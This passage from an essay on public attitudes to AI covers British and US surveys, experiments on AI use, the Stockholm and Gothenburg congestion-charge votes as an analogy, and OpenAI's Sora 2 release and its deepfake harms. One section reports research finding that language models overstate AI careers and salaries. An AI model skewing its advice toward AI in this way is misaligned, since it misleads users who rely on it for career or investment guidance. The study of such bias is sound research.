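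### Britain before and after ChatGPT

Two British surveys come close to comparing attitudes to AI before and after ChatGPT's launch. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute surveyed over 4,000 adults in November 2022, the month that ended with the launch. They repeated the survey two years later with 3,513 people. In a presentation of both surveys, also titled *How do people feel about AI?*, Modhvadia, Sippy and colleagues conclude that people see benefits in the uses of AI but that "concern is increasing".

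The first survey had no questions about chatbots like ChatGPT, so opinions of them could not be compared. The comparison covers uses such as police facial recognition, cancer screening and decisions on welfare benefits. Few people choose to use these systems, and some never notice them, so the rise in concern cannot simply have come from people trying a product. ChatGPT may still have contributed if reading about chatbots led people to worry about AI in general.

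The share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI also rose, from 62% in the earlier survey to 72% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Two-thirds reported experiencing AI harms such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), according to the Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025). People can experience these harms without using a chatbot, and the experience could inform their judgment of AI.

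### Why comparing users with non-users proves little

Many surveys find that people who use AI like it more than people who don't. This is weak evidence that using AI makes people like it, because people who already like it are more likely to try it, an effect researchers call self-selection.

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies how people regard machines with minds, runs the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In late 2024 it put the same questions to 1,099 people chosen to represent the US population and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 64% of the Prolific group had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the national sample. The Prolific group also saw less risk in AI.

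Pauketat and colleagues tried to explain the difference in perceived threat between the two samples. People who often read about AI or watched films about it tended to feel less threatened, whereas people with more direct experiences, such as talking to an AI, tended to feel more threatened, so the results don't show that experience in general reassures people. The researchers found no factor that reliably explained most of the difference, and they doubt that adjusting for such factors would make the two samples match.

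People can also be happy with a chatbot and unhappy about AI. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of American adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say they hurt it, but 40% expect AI to be bad for society and 16% expect it to be good. In a British study, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% felt enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits and 70% felt worried about the risks, so many must have felt both. These views are compatible. A shop assistant may find ChatGPT excellent for writing letters and still worry about fraud or her daughter's job, because she learns little about either from using it.

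### Experiments that gave people AI to use

Experiments avoid self-selection by randomly assigning who uses AI. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own lines of work and gave half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished in 40% less time on average, and their work was 18% better. Both their concern and their excitement about AI rose. This is consistent with use informing people, since someone who sees AI do part of her job well has reason to feel both.

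The effect on attitudes was temporary, however, even though two months later the people who had received ChatGPT were still 1.6 times as likely as the others to use it in their real jobs. Habituation would also produce lasting use and fading concern. But their excitement faded too, and the comparison group was free to try ChatGPT in the meantime, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

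Reactions were more favourable in a British experiment with 1,041 working-age adults. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that using generative AI made attitudes to the technology more positive and did not make people feel more at risk. But those who had used it also gave more support to progressive social policy. A company that measured only how much people liked its product would have counted this as a success and missed that the same people wanted more state protection.

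The effect also depends on what people do with AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment that measured people's attitudes to AI before and after a trial of four AI tools for online discussions. On one of the questions, none of the four tools changed people's answers by a statistically significant amount.

Experiments offer some evidence that trying AI makes people like it, at least for a while. They do not show whether several years of exposure to increasingly capable systems has the same effect, and the national surveys suggest that other influences are stronger.

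### Chatbots that favour AI

Chatbots may also influence public opinion of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news, so some people probably form their opinion of AI partly by asking a chatbot. A chatbot that exaggerated AI's value could improve its own reputation.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the models for lists of five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. The questions did not mention AI, but AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This does not prove bias, because the researchers asked for the best or most promising options at present, and AI may have been a good investment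 or career.

The researchers therefore also asked the models for estimates that could be checked against official records. The models overestimated salaries by 11% on average for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to one related to AI, raised the estimate by about 10%, but in the records the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. Every model erred in the same direction. The models also overestimated graduate numbers more for AI courses than for similar computing courses.

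This is good evidence that the models overrate AI as a career, but that is different from telling people that AI is safe or that companies should build superintelligence. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a more relevant earlier study, which found that language models express more positive attitudes to AGI than people do. Neither finding shows that the models change users' minds.

Chatbots can change people's opinions when instructed to. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants gave their opinion on a topic and then talked to a model instructed to change it. A short warning beforehand helped protect them. People who ask a chatbot for career advice get no such warning, but the chatbot is not usually instructed to persuade them. If chatbots do make people more favourable to AI, the effect has been too weak to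 stop American opinion from hardening against AI. Americans could still have become more worried without it, and no survey can rule this out.

### Too fast, but can anyone stop it?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In the AIMS survey of mid-2023, 49% said so and 2% said it was moving too slowly, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*. In Pew's survey of February 2026, 63% said too fast and 2% too slow. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said too fast, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The pollsters asked different questions, so their results do not establish a trend.

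Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, and that 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. Support for a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. If familiarity were reducing people's objections, support should have fallen. The rise is small, though, and Pauketat and colleagues, who report the 2024 figure, advise caution about such trends. Only 57% supported the ban in the 2024 sample recruited through Prolific, so the choice of respondents made as much difference to the result as the change from 2021 to 2024.

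The choice of answers affects poll results even more. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, offered 1,007 likely voters several choices between two policies. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but also preferred them to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. So a majority can support a ban when pollsters ask about it alone, while only about a fifth choose it when safety standards are the alternative. Respondents can be sincere in both cases, because someone may prefer a ban to nothing and standards to a ban, especially if she assumes that a regulator could stop a system that failed to meet the standards.

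Pollsters have paid less attention to whether people think AI's advance *can* be stopped. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to choose between two descriptions of AI. Forty-nine percent called it the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use, and another 49% called it very different and a threat to humans and society. Neither answer let respondents say that society might decline the technology. In AIMS, 57% thought that humanity could control powerful AI, but controlling a system that exists is different from preventing people from building it.

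This leaves out the distinction between acceptance and resignation, which matters a great deal for iterative deployment. People who accept AI development want it to continue, while people who are resigned to it would rather it stopped or slowed down but believe that nobody can make it do so. Both groups may use ChatGPT every day and say they have got used to it, so figures on use cannot distinguish them. A fall in concern could mean either that people were convinced or that they had given up.

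Pew's 2026 survey shows that use does not imply acceptance. It found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, so at least 12% of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, do both. Some of these users may be resigned, since 67% of adults in the same survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. But a person can think AI is moving too fast and still expect the government to slow it down.

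Belief that AI is inevitable can also make people more willing to use it. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a small study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, some participants said they had believed AI would inevitably improve their lives, which encouraged them to try more uses for it. These participants were hopeful, but other people might come to like AI because they are resigned to its arrival, as people sometimes do with new rules they cannot avoid. In surveys this would look like acceptance, even though it came from a belief that refusal was impossible.

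To detect resignation, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether companies should build more powerful AI, whether they expect companies to build it whatever the public wants, and how they would vote if a vote could stop it. A resigned person would oppose building it, expect it to be built anyway, and vote to stop it. If her opposition disappeared over several years while her view of AI's benefits and dangers stayed the same, that would be much better evidence of habituation than a fall in the number of people who tell Pew they are concerned.

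## Stockholm and Gothenburg's congestion charges: a trial followed by a vote

In 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the city centre for a fixed trial period, stopped the charge, and then held a vote on whether to bring it back. No AI company has done the same with an AI system. Researchers asked residents how they would vote before the trial, during it and for years afterwards, so the case shows how exposure changes opinion in much more detail than polls on AI do. Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, introduced a similar charge in 2013 and held a vote on it the following year, with a very different outcome.

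### Seven months in Stockholm

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor publicly promised not to introduce road tolls in the next term. Her party won, but it needed the Green party's support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge in return. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, describes the uproar that followed. Opponents called for a referendum because they were sure they would win it. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, since people could then vote against the charge and still vote for the party. But the politicians scheduled the referendum for after the trial, alongside the general election of September 2006, and Eliasson considers this timing crucial to what happened.

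The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. It was much shorter than planned, partly because of legal complaints about the purchase of the technology, according to *The Stockholm congestion charging system*. Drivers paid between one and two euros each time they crossed the edge of the inner city on weekdays during the day, up to six euros a day. The target was to cut traffic across that line by 10–15%. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, reports that traffic fell by about 22% compared with 2005 and congestion by 30–50%.

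Support for the charge fell before the trial and rose once it started. The table shows the share of people who said they would vote for the charge, excluding the undecided.

| Survey | State of the charge | Eliasson: would vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| Autumn 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | On trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
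| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) gives support just before the trial as 43%, which makes the change look smaller than it was. In Eliasson's surveys, support was 43% in 2004 but had fallen to 34% by 2005. The measured rise after that is probably slightly too large, because the 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about three points higher than in the county as a whole.

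The authorities stopped the charge at the end of July. On 17 September, city residents voted on whether to make it permanent, and 53% of the valid votes were in favour. Swedish local referendums are only advisory, but all the parties had promised to respect the result. The liberal and conservative parties, which had opposed the charge, won power in both the city and the country that day. As promised, they reinstated the charge in August 2007.

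The result depended on who could vote. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own non-binding referendums, and a majority of votes across the whole county were against the charge. That total overstates the opposition, because most of the municipalities where the charge was more popular held no vote.

Edinburgh residents voted before any charge had started and clearly rejected it. Supporters of trials contrast this with Stockholm's vote after a trial, as the campaign group T&E did in *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. The two cities had different schemes and different politics, so the comparison cannot show that the trial made the difference. Experience of a charge also does not always lead people to support it. Lyon charged drivers for a short period in 1997 and abandoned the charge because the public disliked it.

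### Did people learn, or did they get used to it?

Stockholm's residents may have changed their minds because they learned that the charge brought larger benefits than they expected, or was less expensive and inconvenient. But the status quo effect may also have made them prefer the charge once it was in place. Suppose a driver pays two euros and gets to work ten minutes sooner. Before the charge starts, she thinks mostly about losing the two euros. A year later, the trade-off is the same, but she wants to keep the charge because she now thinks about the ten minutes she would lose if the city abolished it.

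Early studies supported learning as the explanation for the change in attitudes. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009), in *The Stockholm congestion – charging trial 2006*, argued that travel times improved enough for the public to notice, and that this was pivotal to the change. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, gave people a questionnaire before and after the trial. Afterwards, respondents thought that the charge did more to reduce congestion, pollution and parking problems than they had expected, and that it cost them less. Schuitema and colleagues concluded that acceptance had grown because people experienced these benefits.

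Maria Börjesson, a transport economist, describes a "feedback loop" in KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*. People who like the charge are readier to believe that it works, and that belief makes them like it more. If support for the charge and belief that it works rise together, a questionnaire cannot show which came first.

Eliasson therefore looked at whether support and belief in the charge's benefits rose together. Belief grew only a little when the trial began. Between 2006 and 2007 it did not grow, although support rose by twelve points, and by 2010 and 2011 belief had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level while support stayed high. Support also rose among people who would have been expected to stay opposed. It more than tripled from its lowest point among those who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, and it rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid often.

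People also misreported how their own behaviour and opinions had changed. Private car trips across the line fell by around 30%, but the changes drivers reported add up to a fall of only 5–10%, so they seem not to have noticed about three-quarters of the reduction. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in 2007 only 13% remembered having done so.

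This is strong evidence against the idea that people changed their minds mainly because they saw traffic improve, especially after 2006. Eliasson helped design the scheme and co-wrote the 2009 article, so he had reason to prefer that more flattering explanation. His results are less decisive about other things people may have learned. Many had feared overcrowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical breakdowns, and these did not happen. Eliasson accepts that relief may explain some of the change but doubts that it could have changed every group's opinion so much.

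He prefers an explanation from social psychology, though he admits it is partly speculative. Few people have firm views on road pricing, so they base their opinion of it on their views about a more familiar issue, such as taxes or the environment. During the quarrel over the trial, campaigners on both sides made the charge a moral question, which put off even people who would never pay it. After the referendum, all the parties backed the charge and agreed to spend the income on a new bypass. The charge became a technical matter, like a speed limit, and people stopped being angry about it.

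Once the city had voted, a resident who had objected mainly to the mayor's broken promise had a good reason to drop her objection. This part of the process involved neither learning about the charge nor getting used to it.

### Gothenburg voted no and kept the charge

Gothenburg began charging drivers on 1 January 2013. Its politicians had agreed to the charge in 2009, mainly to help pay for a 3.4-billion-euro transport package whose largest item was a rail link under the city centre. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, report that traffic across the charging line fell by about 12%. Support was 27% just before the charge began. In September 2014, after twenty months of charging, 55% of voters wanted to abolish it. The politicians kept it, and in January 2015 they raised the peak rate by 22% to bring in more money.

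Support had nevertheless grown. Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, compared surveys of 1,582 people in November 2012 and 1,426 in November 2013. Excluding undecided respondents, the share in favour rose from 33% to 50%. The surveys also covered general opinions, such as whether taxes are too high and whether air tickets may reasonably cost more at peak times. These answers hardly changed and predicted people's votes on the charge in much the same way in both years. But a person with the same general views and driving habits was more likely to vote yes in 2013 than in 2012. Hess and Börjesson concluded that people had simply come to accept the status quo.

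They reached this conclusion by elimination, because the surveys did not measure the status quo effect. A driver who found paying less trouble than she had feared would also become more likely to vote yes without changing her mind about taxes. Different people also answered each year, so the researchers could not track how any individual's opinion changed. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) tested the learning explanation more directly in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*. They found that none of the rise in support in Gothenburg came from benefits being larger than people had expected, and that status quo bias was the main reason for it.

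However, the effect was not strong enough to win the charge a majority in the referendum. A poll taken just afterwards found 51% in favour, six points more than in the vote itself. Börjesson and Kristoffersson suggest that undecided people may have leaned towards no, or that supporters may be more willing to answer surveys. If so, other polls that leave out the undecided may also make the charge look more popular than it was.

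Support for the charges eventually stopped rising. In Gothenburg it had declined by March 2016, after rates went up and criticism of the rail link grew. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* describes a slight decline in public support after the authorities revised the systems. Habituation alone would not produce this decline, but people who had grown used to one charge could still object to a higher one, or to what the money paid for.

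### Why people come to terms with a change

Psychologists call it rationalisation when people talk themselves into a better opinion of something they are stuck with. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, tested in three field studies whether this increases at the moment a change takes effect.

In San Francisco, Laurin used Facebook advertisements to recruit people for a survey about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered just after the ban began had a better opinion of it than those who answered just before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. In Ontario, 248 smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law was about to forbid it, such as parks and restaurant patios. When Laurin asked some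 of them again after the law began, they gave lower estimates, as if the law had never affected them much. Those surveyed again just before the law began did not change their estimates.

In the largest study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, again a week before his inauguration, and again within three days after it. They were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, which applies Laurin's findings to New York's planned road charge. Even people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony became slightly more favourable.

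Three days are hardly enough to learn how a presidency will turn out, so this is good evidence that a change can gain approval just by becoming real. Laurin also found the effect whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of Trump. That result is less convincing than it looks, because people may not know what has influenced them. Stockholm's residents failed to notice much of the change in their own opinions. The studies also cover only days, whereas opinion in Stockholm shifted over several years.

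Laurin had earlier worked with Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons on why people accept some restrictions and resist others. In an experiment they published in 2012, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Those who also read that the limits would definitely come into force supported them more than a comparison group did. Those who read that there was still a small chance legislators would reject the limits supported them less than the comparison group did.

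This theory fits the fall in Stockholm's support before the trial, when opponents could still hope to prevent it, and the jump after the referendum settled the matter. It fits the rise during the trial less well. Drivers could not avoid the charge in those months, but they knew that it would end in July and that they could vote against its return, so many should have resisted it. Belief in the charge's benefits grew a little during the trial, so learning is plausibly part of the explanation. The 2006 vote therefore probably rested partly on evidence, while habituation and the charge's new legitimacy did more to raise support afterwards.

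The experiment also suggests that telling people that nobody can stop advanced AI may in itself make them more willing to accept it.

### What made the Stockholm trial a choice

Stockholm's residents did not consent to the trial, which their mayor had promised would not happen. But they had a real choice about the permanent charge, and comparing the city with Gothenburg helps to show why.

Stockholm's trial had an end date, so keeping the charge required a new decision. By polling day, driving into the centre had been free for seven weeks. This should have weakened the status quo effect, although some voters may still have thought of the charge as normal. In Gothenburg, the charge was in force when people voted and would continue unless politicians stopped it.

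The trial also included an evaluation programme which, according to Eliasson, published almost thirty reports on subjects from travel times and emissions to deliveries and taxis. Because the authorities had set a target for the fall in traffic beforehand, anyone could compare it with the actual fall. Drivers who don't notice most of the change in their own habits need figures like these. The surveys suggest that many people did not absorb the figures, but campaigners on either side could use them.

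Stockholm could still drop the charge after its trial. Traffic "almost rebounded" to its earlier level when the trial ended, as Eliasson recalls in TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. Rejecting the charge would have wasted much of the roughly 200 million euros that the system cost to plan, build and run for its first year. But it would not have disrupted other plans, because politicians committed the income to the new bypass only after the vote. Gothenburg's politicians had committed the income from their charge before it began, so abolishing it would have left the rail link short of money.

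Finally, Stockholm held a vote, and the parties had promised to follow the result. That promise mattered as much as the vote because the referendum was not binding. Gothenburg also held a vote, but its politicians treated the result largely as unwelcome advice that they were free to ignore.

Even in Stockholm, people voted only on the charge they had tried. In 2006 the authorities had left the Essinge bypass, a main road past the centre, free of charge because they thought this was essential for public acceptance. In a 2013 poll reported by Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 53% of the city's residents opposed charging drivers there. In January 2016 the authorities introduced a charge on the bypass anyway and raised the peak rate for the inner city by 75%, without another referendum. The media hardly criticised the bypass charge, and the public's consent to the first charge had made it easier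 for the authorities to go further without a vote.

Eliasson is uneasy about the lesson politicians might draw from his own case, and asks whether it is ethical to advise them to override public opposition on the grounds that voters will approve afterwards. His colleague Karin Brundell-Freij worries that planners will treat the fact that preferences can change as a mandate to shape them. A later vote partly addresses these concerns, because people who still oppose the charge can vote against it. But if the trial makes some people prefer the charge, whoever imposed the trial has already influenced the vote.

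### Limits of the comparison with AI

A city can switch off a road charge overnight. A company can do the same with a model that runs on its own computers, such as GPT-4o, but not with one that people have downloaded, such as GPT-2. Competitors also keep what they have learned from a system after it is switched off.

Competition also makes a powerful AI system harder to refuse than a congestion charge. If Stockholm had voted no, no rival city would have gained by keeping its own charge. A country that refuses such a system has to consider that another country may use it, and a company that withdraws one may lose customers to a competitor. Developers can then argue that pausing for a vote would only let someone else take the lead.

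Stockholm's residents had also already tried what they were voting on, since the charge that returned in 2007 was essentially the one they had paid in 2006. A vote on the next AI system would concern something more powerful than people had tried. Traffic in Stockholm responded within weeks, but the effects of AI on jobs or education may take years to appear, and a seven-month trial could end before anyone had measured them.

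These problems are greater for frontier models than for particular uses of AI. A school district could use a chatbot for one year, publish the exam results, switch the chatbot off over the summer, and let parents vote before it signed another contract. But the parents would be deciding only about their own schools, and the developer could keep building the next model however they voted.

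## Sora 2, a video generator released to prepare the public

OpenAI's Sora 2 turns a written description into a short, realistic video with sound. The company released the model on 30 September 2025 with a phone app, also called Sora, where users scrolled through one another's clips as on TikTok. Within days of the release, OpenAI described Sora 2 as a way of preparing society, a reason it had also given for ChatGPT, but only after ChatGPT's launch.

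Altman told a16z in October 2025 that it was important "to give society a taste of what's coming", because the world would soon have to deal with video models that could "deepfake anyone". He also wanted people to have fun with Sora and expected it to help AGI research. AP (2026) described the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to TikTok and YouTube.

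### The case for releasing it early

*OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports the fullest version of Altman's argument, from a question session with journalists on 6 October. Altman said that OpenAI would soon no longer have "the only good video model", and that people would then see a great many videos made without its safeguards. He felt that people notice a technology only when OpenAI releases it, not when its staff talk about it. An early release with safeguards would therefore give people time to learn that a convincing video may show something that never happened. He called this "co-evolution" and said he didn't know "anything else that works".

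OpenAI's lead was smaller than this suggests, because Google had released Veo 3, which also generates video with sound, in May 2025. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production judged 36 short clips and recognised those from Veo 3 only 43% of the time. This supports Altman's view that convincing fakes were coming anyway, but it also means that the public had already lost some of its time to prepare. OpenAI shortened that time further on the day of the question session by offering Sora 2 to outside developers, apparently without a watermark. Altman gave no specific answer when journalists asked about safeguards for that version.

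His claim that people notice only releases is also doubtful. In February 2024 OpenAI published sample clips from the first Sora without letting the public use it. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok users who did not usually post about technology were saying how much it frightened them, and one person replied, "RIP reality." The reaction suggests that OpenAI could have shown people what was coming without giving them the tool, though a few alarmed comments do not show what most people noticed, and a sample clip is more vivid than a description. OpenAI had also waited before, releasing the first Sora only in December 2024, after the American election. In March its technology chief, Mira Murati, had said the company still had to work out how to guard against misinformation, and according to Fortune, the election affected its launch plans.

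Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, described a more distant goal in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He said that OpenAI did not want to be "dropping bombshells on the world" and wanted to "start to get society comfortable in figuring out the rules of the road". These rules were for a future in which digital copies of people carry out tasks and report back, "because that is where we are headed long term". Helping society work out rules could be a way of informing it. But Peebles already assumed that the copies were coming, so he was asking society only how to live with them.

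### Six months of Sora

At first the app was invitation-only and limited to iPhones in the United States and Canada. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that every video would carry a visible watermark and hidden data identifying its origin. It also introduced a consent feature, called a "cameo" at launch and later a "character". A user recorded her face and voice, chose who could put her in videos, and could withdraw permission at any time. She could also see and delete every video that included her, even other people's drafts. OpenAI said it took measures to block videos of public figures who had not signed up.

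OpenAI had meant the invitations to slow the app's growth, but Altman told journalists, "that didn't happen". Sora reached first place in Apple's App Store within three days, and Peebles announced that it had passed a million downloads in less than five, faster than ChatGPT had. One popular clip showed Altman shoplifting computer chips, according to Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025). The Guardian found more harmful clips, including fake bomb scares, fake footage of the wars in Gaza and Myanmar, and wrestlers attacking the late physicist Stephen Hawking, EnterpriseAM reports. A group that monitors extremism found that Holocaust-denial videos made with Sora 2 had collected hundreds of thousands of likes on Instagram within days, according to Dataconomy.

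The people with the most power to object won changes quickly. OpenAI had told film studios and other copyright owners that Sora could use their characters unless they opted out. Three days after the launch, Altman said the company would ask for permission instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. That weekend, OpenAI let users who had shared their likeness set conditions on its use, such as no political videos. On 16 October it agreed with Martin Luther King Jr.'s family to prevent "disrespectful depictions" of him while it worked on better safeguards (Fortune (2025)). Four days later it announced stronger protection for voices and faces after talks with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several talent agencies and the actor Bryan Cranston, who had appeared in videos without his consent.

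OpenAI also suggested that its restrictions were temporary. In early October it said that "overmoderation is super frustrating" for users, but that it was important to be conservative "while the world is still adjusting to this new technology". Altman said the company would find ways to allow more over time. Loosening the restrictions is reasonable if people have learned to check where a video comes from, but not if they have merely got used to fakes.

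The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that downloads of the Sora app fell by 45% in January 2026, to 1.2 million. On 24 March, one day after publishing advice on how to use Sora safely, OpenAI announced it was closing it. The company said it needed to focus as demand for computing grew, and that the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robots. Field (2026) reported in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that the app seemed to use a huge amount of computing without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it had fallen behind competing models. OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney. The app stopped working on 26 April.

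At the launch, Altman proposed judging Sora by whether most users felt, after six months, that it had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would change it and, if that failed, close it (The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*). The closure came almost exactly six months later, but the company's explanation did not mention users' lives or say whether society was now ready for convincing fakes. Stockholm set a target for its traffic trial in advance and published reports on the results. OpenAI set no target for public preparedness and published no reports on it, so evidence of whether the release prepared the public has to come from other researchers.

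### Can people recognise a generated video?

The best evidence would come from giving similar people the same test before and after the launch. Each available study tested people only once, so it shows how well they could recognise fakes but not whether Sora helped.

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 clips each of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real, and the rest came from the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People judged 62.5% of the clips correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The study of 87 viewers found 60%, but its clips were too different for the two figures to show a trend. Viewers in both studies saw the clips without sound, which may have removed useful clues.

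People who used AI tools more often did better in Xue and colleagues' test, as Altman would hope, but they also overestimated their ability more. Self-selection may explain their better scores, so the result doesn't prove that using the tools taught them anything. The least accurate quarter of participants predicted they would get 59% right and got 45%. People who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share clips they believed were real. Familiarity could therefore make people better at spotting fakes while leaving them too confident about the ones they miss.

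Viewers also mistook real clips for AI-generated ones, about 37% of the time in Xue and colleagues' study and 36% in Sarfraz and colleagues'. The share was 52% for real footage of nature. Participants in the Sarfraz study answered "real" slightly more than half the time, so its averages do not support the paper's conclusion that viewers have a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic. Xue and colleagues found no clear leaning either way. The results do show that many people cannot confidently accept real footage after being warned that some clips are fake. A politician caught on camera could exploit this doubt by claiming that a real recording was AI-generated.

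People scrolling through an app may not be thinking about fakes. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Some users checked shadows, reflections and splashing water for mistakes. Others wrote things like "Forgot this was AI for a second", although every video in the app was generated. Several suspected that the other commenters were bots. The researchers chose busy comment threads and excluded very short comments, so they cannot tell how common these reactions were.

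*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching real and generated clips. It found that where people looked depended on whether they believed a clip was real, not on whether it actually was.

None of this shows that Altman failed in his more modest aim of making people understand that "the playing field changed". Someone who fails a recognition test can still know to find out who filmed a video before believing it. But the studies do not measure whether people check sources more often, and OpenAI published no evidence that they do.

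### Did lawmakers use the time?

Altman told a16z that he expected "some really bad stuff to happen" because of AI and that society would develop guardrails. He also said that most regulation probably has a lot of downside, and that probably only extremely capable future models deserve careful safety testing. He therefore wanted society to adapt to generated video but had little enthusiasm for regulation, one of the main ways it could do so.

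American lawmakers had begun to address deepfakes before Sora 2's release. In 2024, senators introduced the NO FAKES Act, which would ban unauthorised digital replicas of people. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint. New York's legislature passed a bill on the commercial use of dead people's digital likenesses in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December. Denmark's government also proposed giving people rights over deepfakes of themselves in the summer of 2025.

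Sora gave supporters of the NO FAKES Act a new example. SAG-AFTRA, Cranston and the agencies backed the bill when they announced their agreement with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. But the most urgent response during Sora's six months was to a different product, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the turn of the year, Grok users produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. In January 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue, and the British government said it would immediately bring into force an offence, already approved by Parliament, of creating such images of adults.

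Altman had been right that a competitor with weaker safeguards would soon cause trouble. But institutions hurried to act only after Grok had harmed people, which suggests that Sora had not prepared them. The agreements Sora did produce were mostly between OpenAI and those who had complained to it. They did not bind other companies and lost most of their practical effect when the app closed.

### Whose consent did OpenAI ask for?

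OpenAI gave its best treatment to living people who signed up for the consent feature. They agreed beforehand and could refuse or change their minds. Altman was surprised to learn from the release that many people had "in-between" feelings and would lend their faces only under certain conditions.

The feature did not protect everyone. OpenAI called the videos of Cranston "unintentional generations". Field reported that people had allegedly made lookalikes close enough to frighten or threaten someone. Dead people could not sign up, and their families had to complain afterwards. Under *Creating with Sora safely*, the safety advice OpenAI published just before closing the app, users could also turn photos of family and friends into videos after declaring that those people had agreed. OpenAI said stricter limits applied to these videos, but it now relied on the uploader's word instead of hearing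 from the person in the photo. *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that not every American state gives people a right to control the use of their likeness, so someone who objected might have little help from the law.

Copyright owners had to opt out to stop OpenAI from using their characters, and failing to opt out is not consent. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that the company had spoken to many copyright owners before the launch, and that video affected people more strongly than still images had. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was testing how people would react to copyright infringement becoming normal. There is no proof of this, and Altman's explanation is also plausible. Either way, film studios had recently sued other makers of AI images and video, so OpenAI had good reason to listen to them.

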